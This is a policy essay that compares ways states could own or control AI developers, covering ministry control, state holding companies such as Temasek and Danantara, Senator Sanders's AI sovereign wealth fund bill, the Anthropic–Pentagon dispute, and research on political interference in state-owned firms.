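A ministry-controlled developer gets its money through the ministry's budget, which the legislature normally votes on once a year. Legislators therefore have real power over the developer, because they can refuse to fund it. Annual budgets suit AI development badly, though, because the developer has to order the chips and electricity for a large training run well in advance.

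If the developer has a board, senior officials sit on it or oversee it. They can tell the minister within days what the engineers have found. They also pass the minister's wishes on to the developer, often without putting them in writing.

The minister appoints the head of the developer and can dismiss that person at any time without giving a reason. This discourages frank advice, but it makes the ministry model the fastest of the three at stopping work. A minister who hears of an alarming test result can halt the work that afternoon, because no board has to meet first and no statute prevents it.

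The minister can also give orders, and Britain has a useful way of making ministers take responsibility for theirs. The top civil servant in each ministry answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If this official considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, the official can refuse to go ahead without a written direction. If the minister signs one, the official carries it out, but the minister is then responsible and the ministry normally publishes the direction. A government could give the head of safety at its AI developer the same right to require a written direction before going ahead with a release they object to.

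The ministry's other major power is classification. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it. A ministry could treat model weights and dangerous test results the same way, which would make them harder to steal but would also hide failed tests from most of the people who might object.

### Abu Dhabi's research council

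The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, answers to a government council instead of a ministry, but the line of command is much the same. The emirate set up this council, the Advanced Technology Research Council, in 2020 to decide its research policy and fund the work. Within the council, Aspire sets research challenges, the Institute does the research, and VentureOne turns the results into businesses. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, has also been an adviser to the president of the Emirates, who is Abu Dhabi's ruler.

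When one body controls strategy, funding and commercial use, it can make decisions quickly. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B under a licence that charged royalties to successful commercial users, then dropped the royalties within weeks. Under this arrangement, the body that pays for a model also benefits when its launch goes well.

The Institute is decent evidence that a government body can produce respected AI models, but not that ministry control makes a developer answerable to the public. Abu Dhabi has the ministry's chain of command, but ministers there don't answer to voters. The Emirates' national assembly only advises, the rulers appoint half of its members, and it can't vote a minister out.

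### Making public agencies of OpenAI and Anthropic

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want a version that answers to voters. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they doubt that either company can stay profitable, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away similar ones. If investors come to the same conclusion and the companies fail, they argue, the government should take them over, because a great many people would miss their products.

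That condition had not been met by early December 2026. A failing company is cheap to buy, which avoids the high price that troubles other plans for nationalisation, but its best engineers may leave before the government takes over.

Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that invents new models would work like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing it as part of a federal research budget of about $200 billion. The part that runs the models for users would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no large exit payout, and researchers' pay would follow civil service scales. The agencies would take no advertising money, train only on properly licensed data and give up the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence.

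The proposal to make the developers "US government agencies" is a form of ministry control, as are its pay rules. Those rules are stricter than the ones at America's contractor-run weapons laboratories and closer to those at NASA, which mostly employs civil servants at its own centres. The research side resembles a national laboratory in its public mission and its reliance on scientists to choose promising lines of work. The utility side is neither a ministry nor a national laboratory, and a regional owner could be largely independent of any federal minister.

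Schneier and Sanders don't say who would appoint the head of the research agency, or who could order or block a release. Those details would determine how much control a ministry had. The proposal's strongest safety argument is that it could slow development, because two public agencies would have less reason to outdo each other with ever larger training runs, and the government could limit training according to its costs and benefits. But Google, other private laboratories and China would still be racing, and a president might well want the agencies to join them.

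### Control without ownership

A state may not need to own private AI developers to get most of the control it wants over them. Under "soft nationalization", it adds one power after another without changing who owns the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States and describes how it might proceed. First, the government demands information, such as test results and reports on large computing clusters. Then it attaches conditions to risky releases and decides who may use them. Next, it draws the developers into classified work and directs some of their computing capacity. It seizes the companies outright only if these measures fail or a crisis hits.

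A June 2026 executive order fits the early part of that sequence. It rejected licences for advanced models but invited developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The article describes China as further along in practice, with less need to seize private laboratories because the state already steers them through registration rules, purchasing and access to computing power. Both governments also have reason to fear that a takeover would drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable.

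A serious challenge to the ministry model is that inspection, purchasing power and a say over releases may give a government enough control, and it can have all three without buying a company or turning its engineers into civil servants.

Without a ministry in charge, nobody may know who makes the decisions. In June, the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the response. According to The Cairo Review, the companies and several agencies seem to have made up the decision process as they went along. If a ministry had owned the model, the minister could still have decided badly, but journalists and legislators would have known who was responsible and whom to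 question.

### When the customer is also the owner

A private developer can refuse a ministry's terms in a way that the ministry's own developer could not, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

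On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Those threats are hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Associated Press).

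Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set one aside, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

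On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to. In the meantime, the second designation stands. In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

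Supporters of ministry control see Anthropic's dispute with the government over military use of its AI as a good reason for the state to own the developer. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can refuse the military's business but shouldn't become part of the military's systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters never chose Anthropic's chief executive, and another company might set foolish limits. The appeals court's majority also worried that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. A ministry that owned the developer would control that training.

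But ownership would also have changed how the disagreement unfolded. If the head of a ministry's developer thought a model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they could write a memo, and the minister could overrule it. The developer could not sue its own ministry the way Anthropic sued the government. Its staff would also have less freedom to argue in public, since the US Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The emails and draft contracts that Judge Lin examined might have been classified advice.

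The private veto had limited effect. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Pentagon and could not see how the military used Claude. Its refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from looking for the same capability elsewhere, but it did force the government to argue its case in court, though the company suffered considerable harm in the process. A ministry-controlled developer would need some other way to get a refusal considered by people outside the ministry.

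### The release case in a ministry

Suppose the developer is a division of the technology ministry. The head of safety tells the director about the failed test, and the minister knows by evening. The minister can ask the intelligence services whether hostile groups are likely to find the fault and whether the rival country is really about to announce something. If the answers are yes to the first question and no to the second, the minister has better grounds for waiting than most company boards could have had. The minister also has enough influence over the summit to replace the launch with a closed demonstration. The matter is settled in a few days, and the engineers get their ten weeks.

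A minister who still wants to launch can order it. If the director objects, the minister can appoint a new one within days. If the head of safety can demand a written direction, the minister must sign a letter acknowledging the failed test and ordering the release anyway. Many politicians would hesitate to sign because the letter could end their career, but one who expects the summit to help win an election might do it.

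The model is then released seven weeks before the fix is ready. If the ministry publishes the letter at once, the opposition can demand answers before the summit. If the ministry classifies it, the questions may come much later, and the minister may have left the post by then. British ministers, for example, often spend only about two years in a post.

### A minister who gains from the launch

The objection to putting a ministry in charge is that the minister both takes credit for a launch and decides whether the model is safe enough to launch. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest for 20 years, even though its leaders had more legal protection than the leaders of most ministries have.

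Defenders reply that ministers answer to parliament. This argument has some merit, because a minister who expects to explain a disaster in public has a reason to avoid one. But the minister's party often holds the majority, and Holifield's advice to Weinberg suggests that legislators who specialise in a technology can become as attached to it as the people building it. A rule that sent every written direction on safety straight to a committee of legislators with security clearance, including opposition members, would at least give critics a chance to object before the launch.

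Supporters of ministry control have a better reply, which is to set up a separate regulator. Britain's atomic weapons company shows that one can work alongside close ministerial control and heavy secrecy. From 2014 the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses the company's sites, answered to Parliament through the work and pensions ministry, which does not build reactors or make warheads. But the Office checks the safety of the sites and leaves warhead design to the defence ministry. With AI, the main danger is the model itself, so the regulator would have to judge the product, a task that Britain leaves to the ministry in the case of warheads.

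A regulator can also lose its independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president whose government owned an AI developer would have an even stronger motive to remove a regulator who was holding up its releases. And public bodies don't always obey safety law as readily as private firms do.

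A government that wanted both a ministry-run developer and a credible check on it would need a regulator with authority over the state's own models, staff cleared to read classified tests, and the power to report directly to parliament without going through the minister. The minister could still stop any release immediately, but could start one only with the regulator's consent. Some ministers would object, since they were drawn to the ministry model by the freedom to act without anyone's permission.

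## The case for a state holding company

The holding-company model moves the state's entire ownership role from ministers to a separate company. Thabane (2024), in *Rebooting State-Owned Companies in South Africa*, traces the reasoning to Goh Keng Swee, a Singaporean minister who in 1972 called it a tragic illusion that politicians and civil servants could do the work of entrepreneurs. Two years later, Singapore's government transferred 35 state companies to a new parent, Temasek, and kept responsibility for policy and regulation.

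The strongest argument for a state holding company is that owning companies well is a skilled job, and few ministers hold office long enough to learn it. A holding company's only job is ownership, so its staff spend all year choosing directors, reading accounts and questioning chief executives across many businesses. It can pay them what private investors pay, and they stay in their jobs through elections and cabinet reshuffles. The holding company also doesn't write AI policy or enforce safety rules, so a regulator who finds that a model breaks those rules doesn't work for the model's owner.

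A holding company helps safety most by limiting how officials can give the developer instructions. A developer inside a ministry may get instructions from the minister, the minister's advisers, the budget office and the president's staff in the same week, mostly by telephone. A law that sets up a parent company can require ministers to send all instructions in writing to the parent's board, make any other channel unlawful, and require the board to keep the letters. If an adviser still calls the developer's head of safety, the head of safety can refuse to discuss the instruction and report the call.

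### What passes between the two layers

This structure requires settling the same questions twice, once between the government and the holding company and again between the holding company and the developer.

| | Between government and parent | Between parent and developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Government appoints the parent's board, with another body's consent | Parent elects the developer's board, which hires the chief executive |
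| Orders | Government sets a published mandate and can change it only in public | Parent agrees yearly targets but leaves release decisions to the board |
| Money | Parent pays dividends to the treasury | Developer pays dividends to the parent or, in its early years, receives capital from it |
| Information | Parent reports to ministers and the legislature | Developer reports its results, its risks and any failed safety test |

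A holding company that also owns a profitable bank and a port can use their dividends to pay for a training run. The developer then doesn't have to ask the finance minister for the money, but the legislature never votes on the spending.

The holding company's directors would be less well informed than the developer's board. They would read a summary of the summary that the board received, so they would need a right to see the original test report.

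Under ordinary company law, a parent that owns all the shares can replace the developer's board whenever it likes. Its restraint is therefore voluntary unless the developer's founding documents require it. Thabane calls a restrained owner, which only votes its shares and approves major transactions, "defensive", and one that advises managers on strategy and operations "offensive".

### Temasek and its second key

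Singapore's finance ministry owns all of Temasek and, by Thabane's account, behaves as a defensive owner. Temasek does the same with its own companies. When Temasek made a politically controversial investment in Thailand, the government said it had no say in commercial decisions. Temasek's portfolio grew from S$354 million in 1974 to S$403 billion in 2022.

Temasek also prefers to list its companies on the stock exchange and sell part of them to outside investors, including foreign ones, who expect proper accounts and can complain. In strategic companies where it lacks a majority, it likes to keep a golden share, a single share with special veto rights. A state could use a golden share to keep a veto over an AI developer's releases after selling most of the company.

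Singapore's constitution gives Temasek protection that ordinary company law does not. The finance minister can choose Temasek's directors and chief executive, but nobody can appoint or remove them without the consent of the president, whom voters elect separately from parliament. The president can also refuse to approve Temasek's yearly budget if it would draw on past reserves, the wealth that Temasek built up before the current government took office.

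A president who wants to reject an appointment must first consult a council of advisers. If the president rejects it against the council's advice, parliament can override the refusal by a two-thirds vote. The governing People's Action Party has held more than two-thirds of the elected seats since independence, so the safeguard is strongest when the president and the council agree.

The safeguard also depends on what the president can find out. In the 1990s, Ong Teng Cheong, Singapore's first directly elected president, asked for a full account of the state's reserves. Officials told him that valuing its physical assets would take 56 man-years. A guardian for an AI developer would have the same problem if the law gave them a veto over new directors but no right to see safety tests.

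Temasek is less open than its listed companies. Singapore's law treats it as an exempt private company, so it doesn't have to file financial statements with the public registry. Thabane thinks this exemption can compromise transparency. Temasek publishes an annual review voluntarily, but voluntary disclosure would not be enough for a developer of dangerous technology.

### Whether South Africa could copy it

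Thabane asks whether the design would work in South Africa, where the government gave state companies R266.6 billion in bailouts over about ten years. Responsibility for these companies is scattered across government. The national airline and the airports company answered to different ministers, and at one point three departments influenced Eskom, the electricity company. In Singapore, by contrast, the airline's low-cost carriers and engineering businesses all belong to one group under Temasek.

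A parent company would put the scattered holdings under one owner, but Thabane doubts that it would change behaviour. Singapore has very little corruption, it hires on merit, and its politicians chose to leave Temasek alone. Thabane also points out that Singapore's ruling party staked its survival on the companies' success, whereas South African voters kept re-electing the African National Congress, though by shrinking margins, while state companies failed. Temasek also runs smoothly partly because of a political system that a democracy wouldn't want to copy, in which courts, unions and newspapers challenge the government far less than they do in South Africa.

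Thabane proposes a twin-track system. A holding company under ordinary company law would own the purely commercial businesses, and a separate state agency would look after companies with social duties, such as the post office and the public broadcaster. Parliament would help choose the holding company's directors after public nominations, as it does for the broadcaster, although Thabane concedes that a majority party could abuse the process. Active and retired politicians would be kept off the boards, which is stricter than Singapore's practice.

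Hiring shows how hard it would be to apply the holding company model to AI. Temasek lets its companies recruit foreign chief executives when no suitable local candidate is available. South Africa's passenger rail agency dismissed its chief executive for failing to get a security clearance, which the executive could not get as a dual citizen. An AI developer would want the best researchers from any country but would also have secrets to protect, so its owner would have to resolve that conflict before the developer hired anyone.

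### Parents that answer to one person

Indonesia began a much larger experiment in February 2025, when a new law created Danantara, a state investment agency that took over the government's shares in state-owned companies. At the launch, the government put Danantara's assets at more than $900 billion. That figure includes everything the companies own, even loans that state banks have made with their depositors' money. Danantara can freely invest an amount closer to the dividends it collects, which its managers expected to be around $7 billion in the first year. The company in its portfolio most like an AI developer is Telkom, the national telecoms company, which runs data centres. A draft government plan from August 2025 also proposed a sovereign AI fund under Danantara's management.

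In October 2025 another law replaced the ministry of state enterprises with a smaller regulatory agency, which holds a 1% special share in the state companies while Danantara holds the rest. This formally separates the owner from the regulator, but Danantara's first chief executive, Rosan Roeslani, was also the investment minister, and its chief operating officer, Dony Oskaria, became head of the new agency while keeping his post at Danantara. The president appointed them both. Indonesia had no rule against one person holding jobs at Danantara and in government, and the appointments did not require the consent of anyone outside the president's circle.

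The October law fixed one weakness by letting the state audit board audit these companies on its own initiative. Under the February law, the board could examine them only at parliament's request. Indonesia came close to running its largest businesses without a regular public auditor, a risk that a state should consider if it plans to put an AI developer under a parent company.

Malaysia's 1MDB shows how much damage one person at the top of a holding structure can do. The government set up the state investment company in 2009. Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister, so he represented the only shareholder, and he chaired 1MDB's board of advisers. The company's articles required his written approval for major investments and for any change of directors. American prosecutors later estimated that more than $4.5 billion had been stolen from 1MDB.

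1MDB, Malaysia's state investment fund, had a board, published accounts and, over time, three of the world's four biggest audit firms. In September 2009 its directors approved $1 billion for a joint venture with an oil company, and managers sent $700 million of it to a company that belonged to an associate of Prime Minister Najib Razak. The chairman, Mohd Bakke Salleh, objected and resigned within weeks. His departure changed nothing because Najib, who had approved the deal, also had the power to replace him. When the auditor-general investigated, the government classified the report, and Malaysians could read it only after they voted Najib out in 2018. Courts convicted him in 2020 and again in December 2025.

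In Singapore, the president could have stopped a prime minister from replacing such a chairman, but Malaysia had no equivalent check. At an AI developer, it would be even more important for a resigning director's warning to reach someone who could act on it before a release.

### Humain and Sber

Humain's two state shareholders are the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and Aramco. When Humain launched, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired both Humain and the fund, and the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, chaired Aramco. This overlap weakens the check that each shareholder could in principle place on the other. The crown prince is also prime minister and chairs the board of the national data and AI authority, so he acts as owner, policymaker and regulator. Aramco's purchase of its stake therefore changed who owns Humain much more than who controls it. The purchase may have improved disclosure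 a little, because a small part of Aramco trades on the Riyadh stock exchange and the company has to announce large deals.

Russia's best-known state AI developer is Sber, a bank formerly called Sberbank that makes the GigaChat language models. The Russian state owns half of its shares plus one. Until 2020, the central bank held this stake while also regulating Sber. The government then bought the stake with money from its National Wealth Fund, largely to end the conflict of interest. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, became chairman of the supervisory board, which tied Sber more closely to the cabinet.

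Private investors own the rest of Sber, which ought to bring the kind of scrutiny that Temasek gets from its co-owners. But in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the central bank let Russian banks stop publishing their full accounts, and Sber stopped for a time. Sber also helped draft Russia's national AI strategy in 2019, sells AI products and has a minister as its chair, so it is far from the separation that justifies a holding company.

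### A fund that owns half of every large developer

The United States has no parent company of this kind, but Senator Sanders has proposed one. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give a public fund half of every large AI company through newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. If the company later sold 10 million more shares to investors, it would have to issue another 10 million to the fund.

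Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Its definition of AI includes data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, which is broad enough to include a chipmaker such as Nvidia. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start at $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

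Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would act as the parent company. It would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allow. Sanders's office says the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would appoint four commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, all with the Senate's consent. The Act's summary provides for a chair, a vice-chair and one seat each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

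On paper, commissioners would be better protected from dismissal than Temasek's directors. They would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only on the grounds that apply to nuclear regulators. But those limits did not stop President Trump from dismissing a nuclear regulator in 2025. The bill also does not specify how many names a list must contain, so a leader could send just one. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists, though no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

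To prevent conflicts of interest, the bill sensibly bars commissioners from owning shares in the companies, having worked for one in the previous two years, or taking a job at one for five years after leaving office. But it also caps staff pay at a federal rate below $200,000 a year, which removes one of the main advantages of a holding company. Leading AI laboratories pay experienced safety researchers several times as much.

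The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank these goals. It also bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. That is a reasonable defence against a government cartel, but if two developers were racing towards the same risky release, the commission might break the law by instructing both to wait.

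The disclosure rules also have a gap. The commission must publish its votes every quarter, but its annual report on boardroom activity covers only commissioners who sit on company boards, and another clause bars them from doing so. The drafters presumably meant the directors whom the commission appoints. Even if it covered them, the report could omit confidential company information, which would probably include a failed safety test.

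The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee the day it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* says the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it on constitutional grounds.

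### When the two halves disagree

A stake of exactly half is awkward because the Sanders bill has no clause for breaking a tie. Before Sanders introduced the bill, The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* described equal representation for the government on each board, but the bill doesn't guarantee this.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and in Delaware the director candidates with the most votes normally win. A fund with half the shares could therefore elect the entire board if even a few private shareholders failed to vote. If every private share went to a rival set of candidates, the vote would tie and the existing directors would stay on. The board would be evenly divided only through a bargain or a special rule in the company's charter.

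Anthropic has such a rule. A trust with no financial stake in the company holds a special class of shares that elects most of the board, which is meant to keep the company to its safety mission. The bill would give the fund half of every class of share, including this one. The trust could then elect those directors only with the commission's agreement, so the seats could end up in dispute even though both they and the bill are meant to protect the public interest.

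If a board divides evenly over a release, the motion fails, so the outcome depends on what the motion proposed. If the company's rules require the board to approve each release, the public directors can stop one by voting no. If the chief executive may release models unless the board objects, a tie lets the launch go ahead. The bill doesn't specify which decisions must come to the board, so it doesn't guarantee the public directors the blocking power it promises.

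A long deadlock could end up in court, since Delaware judges can appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors are too divided to make decisions. But a judge would be poorly suited to settle a dispute about a safety test. Germany has a simpler method for its largest companies, where workers elect half of the supervisory board and the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, gets a second vote if a tie persists. For an AI developer, the simplest rule would be to require a majority that includes at least one public director for any release, and to let either half of the board order a short delay.

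### Smaller stakes

The talks between the White House and OpenAI concern a much smaller holding. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. The administration had not decided how to use the shares. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

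The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details as of July, and no agreement seems to have followed by early December 2026. Such an agreement would have had plenty of precedent. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, counts more than a dozen companies in which the administration has taken direct equity stakes.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would not let the government stop a release. The government holds twice as much of Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. US Steel is a better model for control, because the government's golden share there lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over releases would do more for safety than 5% of the stock, or possibly even 50%, and the government could hold it without any financial interest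 in the share price.

### The release case under a parent company

The developer should have a parent company with the best of these features. The law would rank safety above returns, an elected president would have to consent to any change in the parent's board, and the developer would have to send the parent the unedited results of every failed test. The developer's board would decide on releases.

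The developer's board learns of the failed test in the first week and decides to take ten weeks to fix the fault. The minister is not allowed to contact the developer, so writes to the parent company and asks for a launch at the summit. The parent's directors already have the test report. The parent also owns a bank and a telecoms company that plan to use the model, and a fault would cost those businesses money. The directors reply that releases are the developer's decision and suggest a closed demonstration, which the developer's board accepts.

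A determined minister would now have to replace two boards in less than three weeks. The president might refuse to consent to new directors at the parent. Even if the president agreed, those directors would have to remove the developer's board. A sole shareholder can normally do that with one signed resolution, so the developer's articles should require at least a month's notice.

If the parent resembled Danantara in its first year, its chief executive could also be the minister. That person could sign the resolution on the afternoon of the failed test, and the file would show an ordinary exercise of shareholder rights and contain no ministerial direction.

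In a third scenario, the minister never interferes. The parent is planning to sell a tenth of the developer to foreign investors next month, and its bankers say a successful launch would raise the price. The parent's chief executive, whose bonus depends on the portfolio's value, asks the developer's board whether the fault is really so serious.

### An owner that needs the returns

A holding company is disciplined by having to earn money, but for an AI developer that pressure can be the problem. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the US government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

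The Sanders bill would create a bigger incentive. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year, and the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that dividends would cover the payments, although he acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. Once households expected $1,000 a year, the commissioners would find it hard to delay a product that might pay for it. The bill does forbid the fund to rescue a failing AI company, so the company's managers couldn't count on the fund to cover their losses.

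Defenders of the holding model answer that a holding company puts returns first only by default. The founding law can put safety first, leave the developer's value out of the parent's targets and bonuses, and require the parent to support any delay that follows a failed test. A ten-week delay at one company barely affects the overall returns of a parent that owns many, whereas a developer that stood alone might run short of cash.

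That reply is reasonable, but it changes the model it defends. Thabane attributes Temasek's success partly to its single commercial purpose, because managers with one goal have fewer excuses and ministers have fewer openings to interfere. Under the twin-track plan, the holding company would not include companies with important duties besides profit. An AI developer that must put safety first looks more like the public broadcaster than the airline, so it would probably be excluded too.

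A government could give the developer its own parent company, with safety as its first duty and no other companies to manage. This arrangement would keep the formal channel and the second key but lose the dividends from the bank and the port. In a ten-week delay, the developer would therefore again depend on the finance minister for money unless the legislature had already set some aside.

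## Does distance from ministers prevent political capture?

An arm's-length statute and a holding company both depend on ministers mostly giving up on favours they can't lawfully order. Supporters of distance think this is realistic because a minister who has to put a request in writing before parliament will ask for less. Sceptics reply that the minister still wants the favour and the managers still want to keep their jobs, so they will reach an unwritten understanding. If the sceptics are right, distance could even do some harm, because such an understanding is harder for an investigator to find than an order.

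### What a favour costs a minister

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a model in *Politicians and Firms* (1994) that helps explain both views. A politician wants a company to employ more people than it needs, because jobs win votes. The company's manager wants profits. If the manager has the right to decide how many people the company hires, the politician can offer the company a subsidy from the treasury to hire more. If the politician has that right, the manager can offer the politician a bribe to leave the company alone. They make a deal if it leaves both of them better off.

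Taxpayers fund the subsidy but take no part in the bargaining, so the politician's only concern about spending their money is the political trouble it causes.

Suppose a minister wants a state-owned AI developer to create 400 unnecessary jobs in a closely contested district. The jobs would cost the company $40 million, and the votes they bring are worth 25 points to the minister. The political damage to the minister, measured in the same points, depends on how the minister gets the jobs.

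| Who decides on hiring | What the minister does | Political cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | Orders the jobs; company profits fall, and few voters notice (0.1 points per $1 million) | 4 | The company hires |
| The manager | Pays a $40 million subsidy from a large, obscure budget (0.5 points per $1 million) | 20 | The minister pays and the company hires |
| The manager | Pays the same subsidy under a published contract (0.8 points per $1 million) | 32 | The minister gives up |
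| The manager | Promises the manager another term in the job | Close to 0 | The company hires |

Distance from ministers can limit political favours when requests must go through a published contract. New Zealand's rule that ministers must agree a price for unprofitable requests makes favours politically harder to grant and sometimes prevents them. But the promise of another term can undermine this distance, because reappointing a manager is legal and can have much the same effect as a bribe. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if politicians and managers can freely bribe each other, the formal right to decide how many workers to employ affects who pays whom but not the number of surplus workers.

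The model is less reassuring about safety than about jobs. Surplus staff cost a company money every month, so its manager has a reason to demand compensation for keeping them. Launching a faulty AI model early may cost the company nothing at first, and most of the harm may fall on other people, so the manager may have little to lose by agreeing and ask for little in return. A personal safety duty like the one at AWE would help if breaking it carried a penalty.

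### Directors, jobs and debt at election time

In her doctoral thesis, *Financial and Economic Consequences of Political Interference within State-Owned Enterprises*, Kuzman (2018) looked for signs of such bargains in 200 majority state-owned companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia, Montenegro, Serbia and Slovenia between 2010 and 2014. She gathered details of 2,120 board members, largely by hand, and counted them as politically connected if they had held a government position, belonged to a party, run for election, or had a relative or friend in politics. About half met that broad definition.

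The six countries held ten parliamentary elections in those years. On average, 19% of a company's directors left each year after serving for at least a year. Turnover was about 9 percentage points higher in election years. The company's profits and sales per employee in the previous year made no measurable difference. Politically connected directors accounted for only about 4 of those 9 points. Kuzman suggests that incoming governments also removed people they merely associated with the previous government. If so, a scientist on an AI developer's board who had never taken part in politics could still lose their seat after an election.

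The companies also had 10 to 12% more employees in the year before an election than in years further from one, and 11 to 13% more in the election year. Afterwards the gap shrank to between 4 and 7%. Debt, which in this study includes unpaid bills and some subsidies, rose by about 29% in the year before an election. Investment rose in the election year and the year after, although the evidence for that is weaker.

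Companies hired staff around elections when more than a quarter of their directors were politically connected. Companies with fewer connected directors did not, but they still borrowed more before elections. Keeping politicians off a board may therefore prevent some favours but not others.

Kuzman also estimated that replacing one in five directors was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) and a fall of about 17% in sales per employee. These falls appeared in the smaller companies. She found no significant effect in the larger half of the sample, where a developer of advanced AI would probably belong.

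These results have some weaknesses. The sample contains 200 companies but only ten elections, and all the companies in a country go through the same elections and recessions. Kuzman compared Serbia and Montenegro, which elected parliaments in 2012, with Bosnia and Herzegovina, which didn't. Turnover rose more in the countries that voted, but the difference was not statistically significant. She also had no private companies for comparison, and they too might hire more people before elections.

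Some of the damage to performance that Kuzman attributes to replacing directors may come from surplus hiring. To separate the effects of turnover from its causes, she assumed that elections affect a company's performance only by changing its board. But her results show that companies also hire more people around elections, and extra staff reduce sales per employee no matter who sits on the board.

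### Slovenia and Croatia

Kuzman concludes that replacing directors for political reasons did not affect the performance of state-owned companies in Slovenia and Croatia, where a central government body oversaw them. This is her most encouraging finding for supporters of distance from ministers, and she recommends such a body to protect companies from interference.

The numbers are less encouraging than that conclusion. In Slovenia and Croatia, changing one director in five was associated with a fall of about 4 percentage points in return on equity, slightly more than in the whole sample. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, but that does not show there was no harm. The fall in sales per employee was much smaller, at under 3%, and just as uncertain. Kuzman had expected the most damage in Serbia and Montenegro, where the cabinet controlled appointments. Return on equity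 there rose when directors changed, though she had only 73 yearly observations.

Directors in Slovenia and Croatia did not keep their seats noticeably longer, either. Average yearly turnover was 18% in Slovenia and 21% in Croatia, compared with 17% in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 20% in Serbia and 21% in Montenegro. If the central bodies helped, it was mainly by limiting the damage from replacing directors.

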